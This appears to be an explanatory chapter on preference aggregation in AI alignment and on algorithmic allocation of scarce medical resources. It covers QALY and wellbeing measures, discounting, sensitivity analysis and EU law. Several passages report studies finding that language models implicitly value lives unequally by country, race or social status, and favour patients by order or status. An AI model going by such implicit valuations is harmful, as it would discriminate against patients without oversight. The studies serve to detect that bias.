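Wojtowicz and colleagues set the zero point of each person's welfare at the level they would get from a model that chooses at random. They then maximise total welfare while keeping every person at or above a floor, which is equivalent to giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. Setting the floor as high as possible gives priority to the worst off. With a floor of zero, nobody does worse than under random choice, and this can be checked without comparing one person's welfare with another's.

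Researchers tested this on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared answers from language models. Pooled training and maximising the total each left some people worse off than random choice would have. Setting a floor, or minimum, for each person limited the harm but lowered the average, mostly because of a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's. A floor of zero means that no one does worse than under random choice, so the only option on a single question that divides people is a coin toss, but over many questions a model can favour each side on the questions that matter most to that side.

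Methods that take account of how strongly people feel also give them a reason to exaggerate. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes an evaluator who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10, while two others give it 6. If this evaluator reports 0 instead of 3, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to the score they want, but the median stays at 6. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody has a reason to lie to a model that settles each question by a vote. This works because the vote ignores how strongly people feel, so a designer has to decide whether exaggeration or the loss of that information is the greater danger.

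Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should make such choices openly, using social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' views. For example, developers could ask a jury to rank several answers to each question, then combine the rankings with a published voting rule before training. Or they could use software to predict how each member of a representative sample would rate an answer, and combine the predictions with an explicit social welfare function. Conitzer and colleagues expect the results to be fairer and more widely accepted. An explicit rule would at least let outsiders see whose views counted and how, which is hard to discover from pooled data.

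### The case against aggregating preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to the goal of aggregating people's preferences. The usual theoretical argument for aggregation is Harsanyi's theorem, which assumes that people and the AI system all rank gambles by expected utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that rationality requires this. They argue that people may be unable to rank two options because the options involve values with no common measure, and that an AI system can be useful without a single ranking of everything.

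Like Sen, they warn that people's preferences can adapt to oppression, so satisfying those preferences may not do them good. A majority may also prefer to exclude a minority, and adding up everyone's preferences can turn that wish into policy.

Moreover, annotators usually judge which answer is more helpful, harmless or truthful, not which would be good for them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that the training already teaches models the standards for a role, and that developers are wrong to describe it as learning preferences. If they are right, a high score means that an answer meets those standards, and the sum of the scores is weak evidence about anyone's welfare.

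In their view, each AI system should follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects could agree on. A good assistant, for instance, would not pretend to know which of two hard choices is better for someone. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, applies the argument to hospitals. Nurses may focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, while doctors may focus on accurate diagnosis. Pooling their judgements could hide this difference, although both professions accept principles such as justice and respect for patients' autonomy.

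Supporters of social choice can reply that people disagree about norms too. Constitutional AI, for example, trains a model on a written list of principles, but Conitzer and colleagues point out that someone still has to decide who contributes to the list and how to combine their suggestions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather seek agreement than add up votes. People who want different outcomes can sometimes accept the same norm, but when they can't, developers need another way to decide.

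Rosenfeld and Xu take nearly the opposite view, that developers should explicitly aim at social welfare. They describe a school that uses a model to choose students for extra help, based on whether the help is likely to get them to pass an exam. The model doesn't account for how much each student would benefit from passing. The school would have to consider this benefit to follow a norm such as "help the students who need it most", but the norm doesn't specify how to assess it when there are more students in need than places.

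The case for role-based norms is strongest for a general assistant, which can often explain the options and let the user decide. An organ allocation program cannot do this, because helping one patient means passing over another. Norms can still rule out some reasons for choosing a patient, such as wealth, but if two patients remain eligible for the same organ, the program needs either a way to compare their claims or a lottery.

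## Language models' own valuations of lives and health

A designer might also supply no measure and ask a language model which patient should get the organ. The answer then depends on how heavily each consideration counts. Nobody chose or wrote down those weights, so researchers have to infer them from the model's choices. They also need to check whether the answers stay the same when the question changes slightly, whether they predict what the model does in real use, and whether anyone could defend them. A model that always picked the richer patient would pass the first two checks, but its choices would be indefensible.

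### Forced choices between outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, inferred utilities for 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth, and had the models choose between two at a time. They asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They usually repeated each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options, because models sometimes favour one letter whatever it stands for.

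They then gave each outcome an average utility *μ* and a spread *σ*, chosen so that the chance of picking x over y fits the formula

Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) ÷ √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ converts a distance on a bell curve into a probability. If both spreads are 1 and x has a utility 1 higher than y, the model should pick x about 76 per cent of the time.

A single set of utilities described the larger models' choices well. For the largest models, less than 1 per cent of the sampled triples of outcomes produced a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow. Consistent answers are not enough to show this, because a model could also give them by reacting in the same way to the tone of each description.

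### From utilities to exchange rates

To compare lives in different countries, the researchers varied the number of people as well as the country. For each country they fitted the curve

utility of *N* lives = *a* × ln *N* + *b*.

Here *b* is the utility of one life, and *a* describes how quickly utility rises with the number of lives. The exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as one life in another.

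Suppose *a* is 0.5 for two countries, and *b* is 0 for the first and 1.15 for the second. One life in the second country has a utility of 1.15. Lives in the first country reach that utility when 0.5 × ln *N* = 1.15, so *N* is about 10 and the rate is about ten lives in the first country for one in the second. Doubling all the utilities, or adding 3 to each, would not change the rate. All the answers also come from one model, so the calculation does not have to put different people's utilities on one scale.

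But the rate depends on *a* as well as on the gap between the countries. With the same gap of 1.15, the rate is about 3 to 1 if *a* is 1 and about 100 to 1 if *a* is 0.25. A model whose choices depend little on the number of lives will therefore appear to value people very unequally, even if it only slightly favours one country.

The logarithm is also a poor guide for a health service, because it values going from 1 life saved to 10 as much as going from 10 to 100. A program that ranked gambles by these utilities would rank saving 10 people for certain and an even chance of saving 1 or 100 equally, although the gamble saves 50.5 people on average.

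### GPT-4o's exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues calculated that for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, one life in Japan was equivalent to roughly ten in the United States. Lives in China ranked above lives in the United States, and lives in Pakistan ranked above both. In a similar comparison by religion, one atheist's life was equivalent to about ten Christian lives. The summary in the first version of the paper gives a less extreme example, in which one life in Tanzania was equivalent to two in Norway.

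Other questions concerned amounts of wellbeing, measured in QALYs. GPT-4o's answers placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, although no value set contains a health weight for software. If asked directly, GPT-4o may deny that it prefers one country's people.

### Later models and objections to the method

A repeat of the experiment in October 2025 found large differences between newer models. GPT-5's answers valued the lives of most racial groups almost equally, but valued a white person's life at about a twentieth of anyone else's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued white lives at about an eighth of black lives. Of the models compared, only Grok 4 Fast came close to valuing lives equally across both race and sex.

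The same experiment gives a reason to distrust such numbers. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" above every other category of immigrant and "illegal aliens" near the bottom. The two phrases describe largely the same people, so a consistent view about whose life matters would rank them similarly. The model may be responding to the sympathy or hostility that usually accompanies each phrase in its training data.

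Critics also question whether the models interpreted the options as a choice about whom to save. The prompt calls the options "observations about the state of the world", so a model could treat them as news. A report that doctors saved a hundred people in a poor country might suggest that healthcare there is improving, which would be good news beyond those hundred lives, while a similar report from a rich country would suggest much less.

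The results also depend on whether a model may answer that it is indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference by always picking the same letter, which becomes a 50 per cent preference when averaged over both orders of the options. As evidence, they show that this averaging improves predictions of choices left out of the fitting. However, a model that would call two lives equal if allowed to may still slightly favour one when forced to choose, and a flat curve can turn that slight preference into a large exchange rate.

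Mazeika later reported that the rates move much closer to 1 when models reason before answering. This matters for real use because a hospital would have little reason to require an immediate one-letter answer about who should live.

### How the task changes the answer

Models' answers depend on context even when they reason first. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) let five models reason briefly before each choice. The models compared 50 outcomes, including preventing a death or adding a life-year in each of seven world regions. They either received the question alone or had to answer it while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

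The broad order barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. Nuclear war stayed near the bottom whatever the model was writing. But about 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts, and the order within the human-life category was among the least stable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI system from modifying itself above preventing a death in six of the seven regions when it was writing a school essay, but in none of them when it was asked the bare question.

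Trhlik and colleagues also divided one outcome's utility by another's, after setting the utility of "no change" to zero. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. The value of a human life relative to a sum of money varied by a factor of 1.89. These figures are not directly comparable with the ten-to-one rate for GPT-4o, which came from curves fitted to different numbers of lives. A ratio of utilities is also unstable when one of them is close to zero, so some of the most extreme shifts may be weak evidence about trade-offs.

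In the original study, preferences stayed stable when the researchers changed the language, the punctuation or the option labels, or placed the question after unrelated computer code. Trhlik and colleagues changed the task the model was doing when it answered, which is more relevant to hospital software. A test that asks the question on its own might not predict how the same model would rank patients while drafting a referral letter.

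### From stated preferences to behaviour

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first had seven models choose between numbers of lives saved in different countries, religions and animal species, and between policies. Utilities fitted to some of these choices correctly predicted 94 per cent of the rest. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated texts. Zhou and Ackerman told them in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition.

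Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the model's favoured outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The tasks did leave room for improvement, because the judges preferred the result 77 per cent of the time when the model was urged in the prompt to do its best. The work was worse when the promise was to fund something plainly harmful.

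This offers some reassurance that models don't quietly do worse work for people they rank low, but less about triage, because choosing between patients is much closer to the original forced choice than writing an essay is. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did match their advice about donations and the requests they refused. *Value Leakage* (2026) did find an effect on effort, as how long models persisted at a task that earned a donation depended on who would receive it.

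*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain results, and inferred from the choices how the models weighed one kind of error against another. These inferred preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did. A hospital would therefore learn more about a model's priorities by testing it on realistic cases than by asking it.

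### Choosing between patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on 14 choices between two patients. The patients differed in age (18, 32, 55 or 90), in how much they drank before their diagnosis and in how many dependents they had. Nine choices varied only one attribute, and five required a trade-off. Each model answered the whole set 60 times.

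Most models agreed with the human majority in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but agreed with it less about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku, unlike most people, preferred patients with fewer dependents, and some other models favoured patients with more dependents only when age and drinking were equal.

The models also showed far less disagreement than people did. On average, 17 per cent of people's answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2 and 6 per cent for most models. The models rarely chose a coin toss, even when the researchers offered one. Training on a small number of human decisions improved agreement and made models more willing to express indecision, but did not fully reproduce the human pattern.

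This comparison is between the variety among many people and the variety within one model. A single person who answered the same questions 60 times might also be consistent, although *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites kidney studies in which individuals' answers were unstable. The difference would still matter in practice. If 83 in 100 doctors would choose one patient, the other has some chance of being chosen when many doctors make the decisions, but none if every hospital uses a model that always follows the majority.

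Murray, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical AI on the Waitlist*, used records of real patients. For each of 20 kidneys, three models either chose one of 15 candidates or ranked all 15. When the records left out blood type, height and weight, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose women more often than their share of the list would predict, and Gemini 2.0 Pro chose men more often. With the medical details included, the choices were closer to proportional. The results sometimes differed when the models ranked everyone instead of choosing one person. Without the medical details, Gemini picked fewer Black candidates as its top choice but placed more of them high in its full rankings. Murray and colleagues did not compare the models with human judges, and proportional selection is a debatable standard if the groups differ in need.

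*Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* (Gandhi and Balas, 2026) removed that ambiguity by telling GPT-5 that both patients had the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit. The study varied eight personal and social attributes across 30,618 choices about who should receive resources such as specialist appointments, home monitoring and grants for rehabilitation equipment. The table shows how often the model would choose a patient with each attribute over an otherwise identical patient without it, averaged over both orders of presenting the patients.

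| Attribute | Compared with | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | 80.7% |
| Black | White | 66.3% |
| Asian | White | 62.8% |
| Large public following | None | 33.9% |
| Major donor | Not a donor | 32.0% |
| Friend of a hospital leader | No connection | 30.6% |
| High-status occupation | Hourly or service work | 30.5% |

The model also chose the patient listed first in 76.6 per cent of cases, so the order in which a clerk entered two names could decide who got an appointment. Age influenced its choices less than race or status did, and the difference between patients aged 30 and 60 was not significant. Disability was not among the eight attributes, so the results do not show whether GPT-5 would treat Ruth and Tom equally.

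Some people might defend the pattern in the table as a correction for existing disadvantage. Equity weights would make such a correction explicit, but GPT-5's choices do not. The choices also don't show how much benefit the model would give up to favour one group, because the two patients in each pair stood to gain the same amount. Gandhi and Balas object mainly that these influences are implicit and unexplained, and so are not subject to clinical oversight.

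*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) gave eleven models, including GPT-5, ethical dilemmas about patients with rare diseases, and found that they put equal distribution of resources ahead of benefit to the patient. A health service that maximises QALYs would consider this a fault, though Harris might approve. The TRIAGE benchmark, described in *Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark*, compares models' answers with established rules for sorting casualties. It uses these rules instead of paid annotators' judgements because annotators often disagree with each other. Doctors already have to justify the rules in public, but the rules cover emergencies better than waiting lists.

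### Models in place of survey respondents

Language models could also supply the data for an explicit measure. A health service might describe each person to a model and ask it to estimate how satisfied they are with their life, instead of surveying thousands of people. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) tested this with four models on 64,000 people in 64 countries and found that the models' accuracy varied across the world.

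Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, repeated the exercise with six newer models and 93,901 people in 66 countries. The models predicted people's answers from their social and economic circumstances and some of their attitudes. The table compares these predictions with the actual answers. The spread is the standard deviation among people at the same income level, averaged over ten levels.

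| | Spread | Rise in satisfaction per income level |
|---|---|---|
| People's answers | 2.17 | 0.217 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.64 | 0.240 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.02 | 0.239 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.98 | 0.249 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.95 | 0.284 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.90 | 0.262 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 | 0.256 |

All six models exaggerated the link between satisfaction and income, by 10 to 31 per cent, and understated the spread of answers, by 24 to 60 per cent. Even the best possible guesses can vary less than people's real answers. If the profiles explain a quarter of the variance in those answers, the best guesses will have only half the standard deviation. The narrower spread causes errors when someone treats the guesses as a population. Suppose a town has an average satisfaction of 7 and the answers follow a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 2.2, about 9 people in 100 are below 4.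 With a standard deviation of 0.9, fewer than 1 in 1,000 are, so a program that searched the guesses for people in distress would find almost nobody.

The models' predictions, like people's own answers, generally varied more among poorer people. But the predictions missed more of the variation in the lowest income group, because answers vary most there. Powdthavee's figures imply a spread in that group of about 3.1 in people's answers and 1.4 in Claude Sonnet 5's predictions. A wellbeing programme would most need to distinguish between people in this group.

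Studies of attitudes have found a similar narrowing. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) built 14,000 artificial respondents from real participants in a European survey and compared the two groups' answers to 15 questions. The real participants' answers varied along nearly ten independent dimensions, and the artificial respondents' along about five. The study concludes that artificial respondents are unsuitable substitutes for individuals. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found that demographic identity predicted attitudes much better in four models' answers than it does among real people.

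None of these studies asked models to value health states, but the same narrowing would distort a time trade-off study. If simulated respondents all valued state 55333 close to its UK average, the results would not reflect the views of the quarter or more of real respondents who considered it no better than being dead. A service that used the lower quartile, as Manski and Mullahy's argument allows, would then greatly underestimate how bad the state is.

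Mazeika and colleagues tried to change a model's values by training a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. The training raised the model's agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. For each question, the assembly consisted of six citizen profiles drawn from US census data and simulated by a larger Llama model. The result shows that developers can change a model's stated preferences, but if the simulated citizens behave like stereotypes, the trained model will learn those stereotypes as the public's values.

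## One decision calculated with several measures, and how to check it

A designer who writes down a measure, instead of leaving the weights to a language model, still has to choose which one. The following invented case has one treatment place and three patients. For now, suppose every forecast is certain.

| Patient | Without treatment | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A | Dies now | 30 years at a health weight of 0.6 and a life satisfaction of 7 |
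| B | Dies now | 20 years at 0.95 and a satisfaction of 8 |
| C | 30 years at 0.4 and a satisfaction of 2 | 30 years at 0.9 and a satisfaction of 7 |

A gains 30 × 0.6 = 18 QALYs, B gains 20 × 0.95 = 19, and C gains 30 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 15. Wellbeing-years depend on the neutral point *n*, the score equivalent to being dead. A gains 30 × (7 − *n*) wellbeing-years and B gains 20 × (8 − *n*). C gains 30 × (7 − 2) = 150 whatever *n* is, because C is alive either way.

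Each cell below shows the patient who ranks first, then the gains of A, B and C. The middle column counts only the first five years, as the British liver score does.

| Measure | Whole forecast | First five years only | Discounted at 3.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years | A (30, 20, 0) | A and B tie (5, 5, 0) | A (19.0, 14.7, 0) |
| QALYs | B (18, 19, 15) | B (3.0, 4.75, 2.5) | B (11.4, 14.0, 9.5) |
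| Wellbeing-years, neutral point 0 | A (210, 160, 150) | B (35, 40, 25) | A (133, 118, 95) |
| Wellbeing-years, neutral point 4 | C (90, 80, 150) | C (15, 20, 25) | C (57, 59, 95) |

Each patient comes first in at least three of the twelve cells, although the medical facts are the same in all of them. The five-year limit disadvantages A most, because A's advantage over B comes entirely after year 20. With a neutral point of 0, A overtakes B only if the software counts outcomes for at least 23 years.

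Discounting doesn't change any of the winners here, but it raises B's lead over A from 1 to 2.6 QALYs because A's extra years come last.

### Which discount rate

British guidance contains two discount rates for health. NICE requires 3.5 per cent, while HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) uses 3.5 per cent for most costs and benefits but 1.5 per cent for effects on health and life. The higher rate is the sum of 0.5 percentage points for impatience, 1 for the risk of catastrophe, and 2 because people will probably be richer later and so get less from each extra pound. The Treasury leaves out the last component for health because an extra year of life does not become less valuable as incomes rise. A year of life gained thirty years from now counts for 0.64 of a year gained now at the lower rate and 0.36 at the higher.

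NICE (2022) reported evidence for lowering the discount rate to 1.5 per cent, but its current manual keeps 3.5 per cent. The manual allows committees to consider 1.5 per cent for treatments that meet three conditions: the patients would otherwise die or have a very severely impaired life, the treatment is likely to restore them to full or near-full health, and the benefit lasts a very long time. If software applied these conditions patient by patient, B could qualify but A could not, because A's health weight stays at 0.6. B's gain would then rise to 16.6 QALYs while A's stayed at 11.4, so A's disability would count against A twice.

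*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury, recommends a single discount rate of 3 per cent for nearly everything, including health. Analysts would first convert health into money and could let that value grow by about 2 per cent a year, which would keep the effective rate for health low. A designer who copied the 3 per cent rate without the growth would undervalue later years.

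### How far each input has to move

An auditor can start by changing one input at a time until a different patient comes first. NICE uses the term "switching value" for the value of the input at which the decision changes, and asks analysts to report how far it is from their best estimate.

| Ranking | Input | Value used | Switching value | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QALYs | A's health weight | 0.6 | 0.633 | A |
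| QALYs | B's health weight | 0.95 | 0.90 | A |
| QALYs | B's survival | 20 years | 18.95 years | A |
| QALYs | C's health weight without treatment | 0.4 | 0.27 | C |
| Wellbeing-years | Neutral point | 0 | 2 | C |

B ranks first on QALYs, but A could easily overtake it if low weights rose more than high ones, as they did in the UK's new value set. On wellbeing-years, A still ranks first with the Treasury's neutral point of 1, but ties with C at a neutral point of 2, the estimate from a small British sample.

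Changing one input at a time can make a ranking look more reliable than it is. B still ranks first if A's weight rises from 0.6 to 0.62 (19 to 18.6), or if B's weight falls from 0.95 to 0.92 (18.4 to 18). If both weights change, A ranks first (18.6 to 18.4). NICE also warns against using switching values for inputs that are closely correlated, and these two weights would come from the same value set.

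### Facts and values

Better data could settle some of the inputs, such as whether B will live 19 years or 20. Whether a year of A's life should count for less than a year of B's is a value judgment that survival data can't settle. The neutral point requires both data and judgment, because researchers can survey people about where they place it, but the hospital must still decide whether to act on their answers.

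*Critical assessment of uncertainty in economic evaluations on influenza vaccines* separates uncertainty about data from uncertainty about method, such as the choice of discount rate and time horizon. *Application of Decision-Analytic Models to Evaluate Integrated Care Interventions for Cardiometabolic Multimorbidity* reviewed models of care for people with several heart and metabolic conditions, and found that only two of the studies covered uncertainty about method, model structure and data as well as differences between patients.

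Averaging over facts makes sense, but averaging over values can hide a disagreement. Suppose half of an ethics committee favours a neutral point of 0 and the other half favours 4. The average gains are 150 for A, 120 for B and 150 for C, so the software would report a tie between A and C, even though half the members think A should clearly have the place and the other half think C should. An auditor should report both results and say who holds which view.

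### Probabilistic sensitivity analysis

Probabilistic sensitivity analysis deals with many uncertain inputs at once. The analyst gives each input a range of possible values, with a probability for each value. The analyst then draws one value for every input, recalculates the result, repeats these two steps thousands of times, and counts how often each option comes first.

Suppose the survival forecasts for A and B follow bell curves with a standard deviation of five years, and their errors are independent. B then gains more QALYs than A in about 57 per cent of the runs. If the same survival model produced both forecasts and its errors were always in the same direction for both patients, B would gain more in 72 per cent. NICE therefore asks analysts to include such correlations and to report the probability that the decision is wrong.

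The method can also correct the central estimate. Suppose a patient has an even chance of living 2 years or 12, and only the first five years count towards the score. Scoring the average forecast of 7 years gives 5, but the patient would score either 2 or 5, which averages 3.5. For this reason, NICE prefers results from a probabilistic analysis unless the model is linear.

The analyst usually holds the structure of the model and the choice of measure fixed, which can produce false confidence. Suppose C's survival is as uncertain as the others'. A gains more wellbeing-years than C in 92 per cent of the runs if the neutral point is 0, but C gains more than A in 98 per cent if it is 4. Each analysis looks almost conclusive, but they support different patients. In *Strategies to identify individuals with monogenic diabetes*, a study of testing for inherited diabetes, the researchers dropped a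 planned probabilistic analysis because it could not fully capture important doubts about the model's structure and would have been misleading. Instead, they varied the assumptions separately.

### Testing by disability and age

An auditor can test whether A's disability affects the decision by copying A's record and changing only the health weight, from 0.6 to 0.95. A's gain rises from 18 to 28.5 QALYs, which moves A from second place to first. The life-year ranking does not change.

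Age is harder to test this way, because changing a birth date also changes a patient's life expectancy. An auditor therefore needs to compare the average scores of older and younger patients who are equally ill, which is how researchers found the pattern in the liver score.

The hospital also needs to check its forecasts for errors in each group. Suppose the model underestimates survival after treatment by three years for people with A's disability. A would actually gain 33 × 0.6 = 19.8 QALYs, and should have come first even by the hospital's own rule. The hospital might never notice the error, because A does not get the treatment. Allocating a few places by lottery would let it observe the missing outcomes, but would give up some expected benefit.

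An auditor who checks many groups will also find some differences by chance. With twenty independent comparisons and the usual 5 per cent significance cut-off, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. NICE considers subgroup effects more credible if analysts predicted them in advance. That guidance is about whether a treatment works better for some patients, but it applies equally to an audit for discrimination.

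These tests require data on disability, which privacy law protects. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lets developers and users of AI systems process such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards.

### Scores that rise when prospects do not

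A model that predicts survival well can still respond to changes that do a patient no good or harm. In liver disease, for example, low blood sodium is a sign of danger, but a diuretic may lower a patient's sodium and make the case look more urgent even if the liver is no worse. C could also benefit from reporting a satisfaction of 0 instead of 2, because the apparent gain from treatment would rise from 150 to 210 wellbeing-years, equal to A's.

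NICE faces a similar problem when a drug trial measures a blood marker instead of survival. It recognises three levels of evidence for using the marker in place of the outcome. The weakest is a plausible biological link, the next is a consistent association in patient data, and the strongest is randomised trials in which a treatment's effect on the marker matches its effect on the outcome. Most allocation scores are based on associations in patient records, which can justify a forecast but do not show that changing an input changes a patient's prospects.

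Auditors can look for records that changed shortly before an offer, then check whether those patients fared as the new score predicted. They can also give the software pairs of records that differ only in something irrelevant, such as which ward took the blood sample. A difference in rank would reveal a fault without a wait of years for survival data.

### When the software should refuse to rank

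The hospital could choose several defensible measures in advance and have the software offer the place only to a patient who ranks first on all of them. In the three-patient case, no patient does, so the software would refer the decision to a committee or draw lots.

The software could still narrow the choice. Suppose a fourth patient, D, would die now without treatment but live 25 years with it, at a health weight of 0.5 and a satisfaction of 6. D gains 25 life-years, 12.5 QALYs and either 150 or 50 wellbeing-years, depending on the neutral point. A gains more on every measure, so the committee need not consider D unless it has a reason the measures don't cover.

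The hospital must decide which measures count as defensible, and this choice can determine the result. If it accepts only neutral points below 2, C no longer comes first on any measure and the dispute is between A and B. If it accepts too many measures, the software will hardly ever reach a decision, and anyone who dislikes a likely winner could ask for another. A committee may also be too slow when an organ will last only hours, so the hospital needs to choose the fallback for such cases beforehand. An auditor should check whether cases from some groups go to the fallback more often than others.

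### Legal duties in Europe

The EU's AI Act treats software that evaluates eligibility for essential public benefits and healthcare as high-risk. It also treats emergency triage systems as high-risk because, according to *Recital 58*, they make decisions in situations critical for life and health. The following examples are based on the European Commission's *Essential Services*.

| What the software does | Status |
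|---|---|
| Ranks people for a limited number of home-care hours | High-risk |
| Prioritises patients in an emergency department, without diagnosing them | High-risk |
| Checks who is eligible for a screening programme and invites them | High-risk |
| Identifies people who need preventive care, without affecting who gets it | Not high-risk under this heading |
| Summarises medical reports for an official who must review them before deciding | Exempt |

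A warning system could therefore move from the fourth row to the first if a hospital started using its alerts to ration appointments. A fixed formula that people wrote by hand may fall outside the Act, because the Act does not cover software that only executes such rules.

The Commission's guidelines on what counts as high-risk are still a draft. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte points out in its commentary *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) that even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

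For the uses in the table, the main duties begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned. They include managing risks, checking data for bias, keeping records and providing human oversight. The amended Act generally exempts systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment cites missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Only one standard had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

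Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. Exceptions, such as decisions authorised by law, require safeguards, and the rules for health data are stricter. If the decision is based on a contract or the person's consent, the safeguards must include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result. The UK loosened its version in 2025 but kept tighter restrictions on decisions that use health data.

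Having a doctor approve every result does not necessarily take a system outside Article 22. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can be an automated decision if others rely on it heavily. Human review is also of little use if the reviewer sees only the final scores. A doctor who sees only 18, 19 and 15 QALYs for A, B and C will probably confirm B, but the full table would let the doctor check that choice.

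### Limits that no total may override

Some actions seem wrong however large the total benefit. Suppose a healthy visitor with 40 QALYs ahead has organs that could save five patients, who would each gain 10. Killing the visitor would produce a net gain of 10 QALYs. A utilitarian can object that people would stop going to hospitals, but the software's calculation counts that effect only if its designers include it.

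Fixed limits also protect against errors in the measure, because a rule against killing or deceiving patients still applies when the software has overestimated a benefit and nobody has noticed. EU law similarly bans a few uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, instead of weighing their benefits case by case.

Designers should build such a limit as a filter, which removes forbidden options before the software ranks the rest. If they instead subtract 100 QALYs for breaking the limit, the software will break it whenever doing so gains more than 100 QALYs.

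The filter should limit which actions the software may recommend and leave the numbers in the calculation unchanged. With a neutral point of 4, C's thirty years without treatment count as −60 wellbeing-years, so the software would rank C's death above living untreated. Raising negative years to zero would prevent this, but it would also reduce C's gain from treatment from 150 to 90, which is no more than A's. A rule that the software may never recommend letting someone die because their life has a low score would protect C without weakening C's claim to treatment.

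Limits also have drawbacks. A ban on any action that might cause a death would rule out surgery, so designers have to say how much risk is acceptable. They can also report how much benefit is lost because of each limit, so that others can judge whether it is worth keeping. A rule that saving lives always comes before improving them would exclude C. It would also leave a thousand people in C's condition untreated for thirty years to give one dying patient another day. It is better to give saving lives extra weight, which a large enough benefit to others can outweigh.
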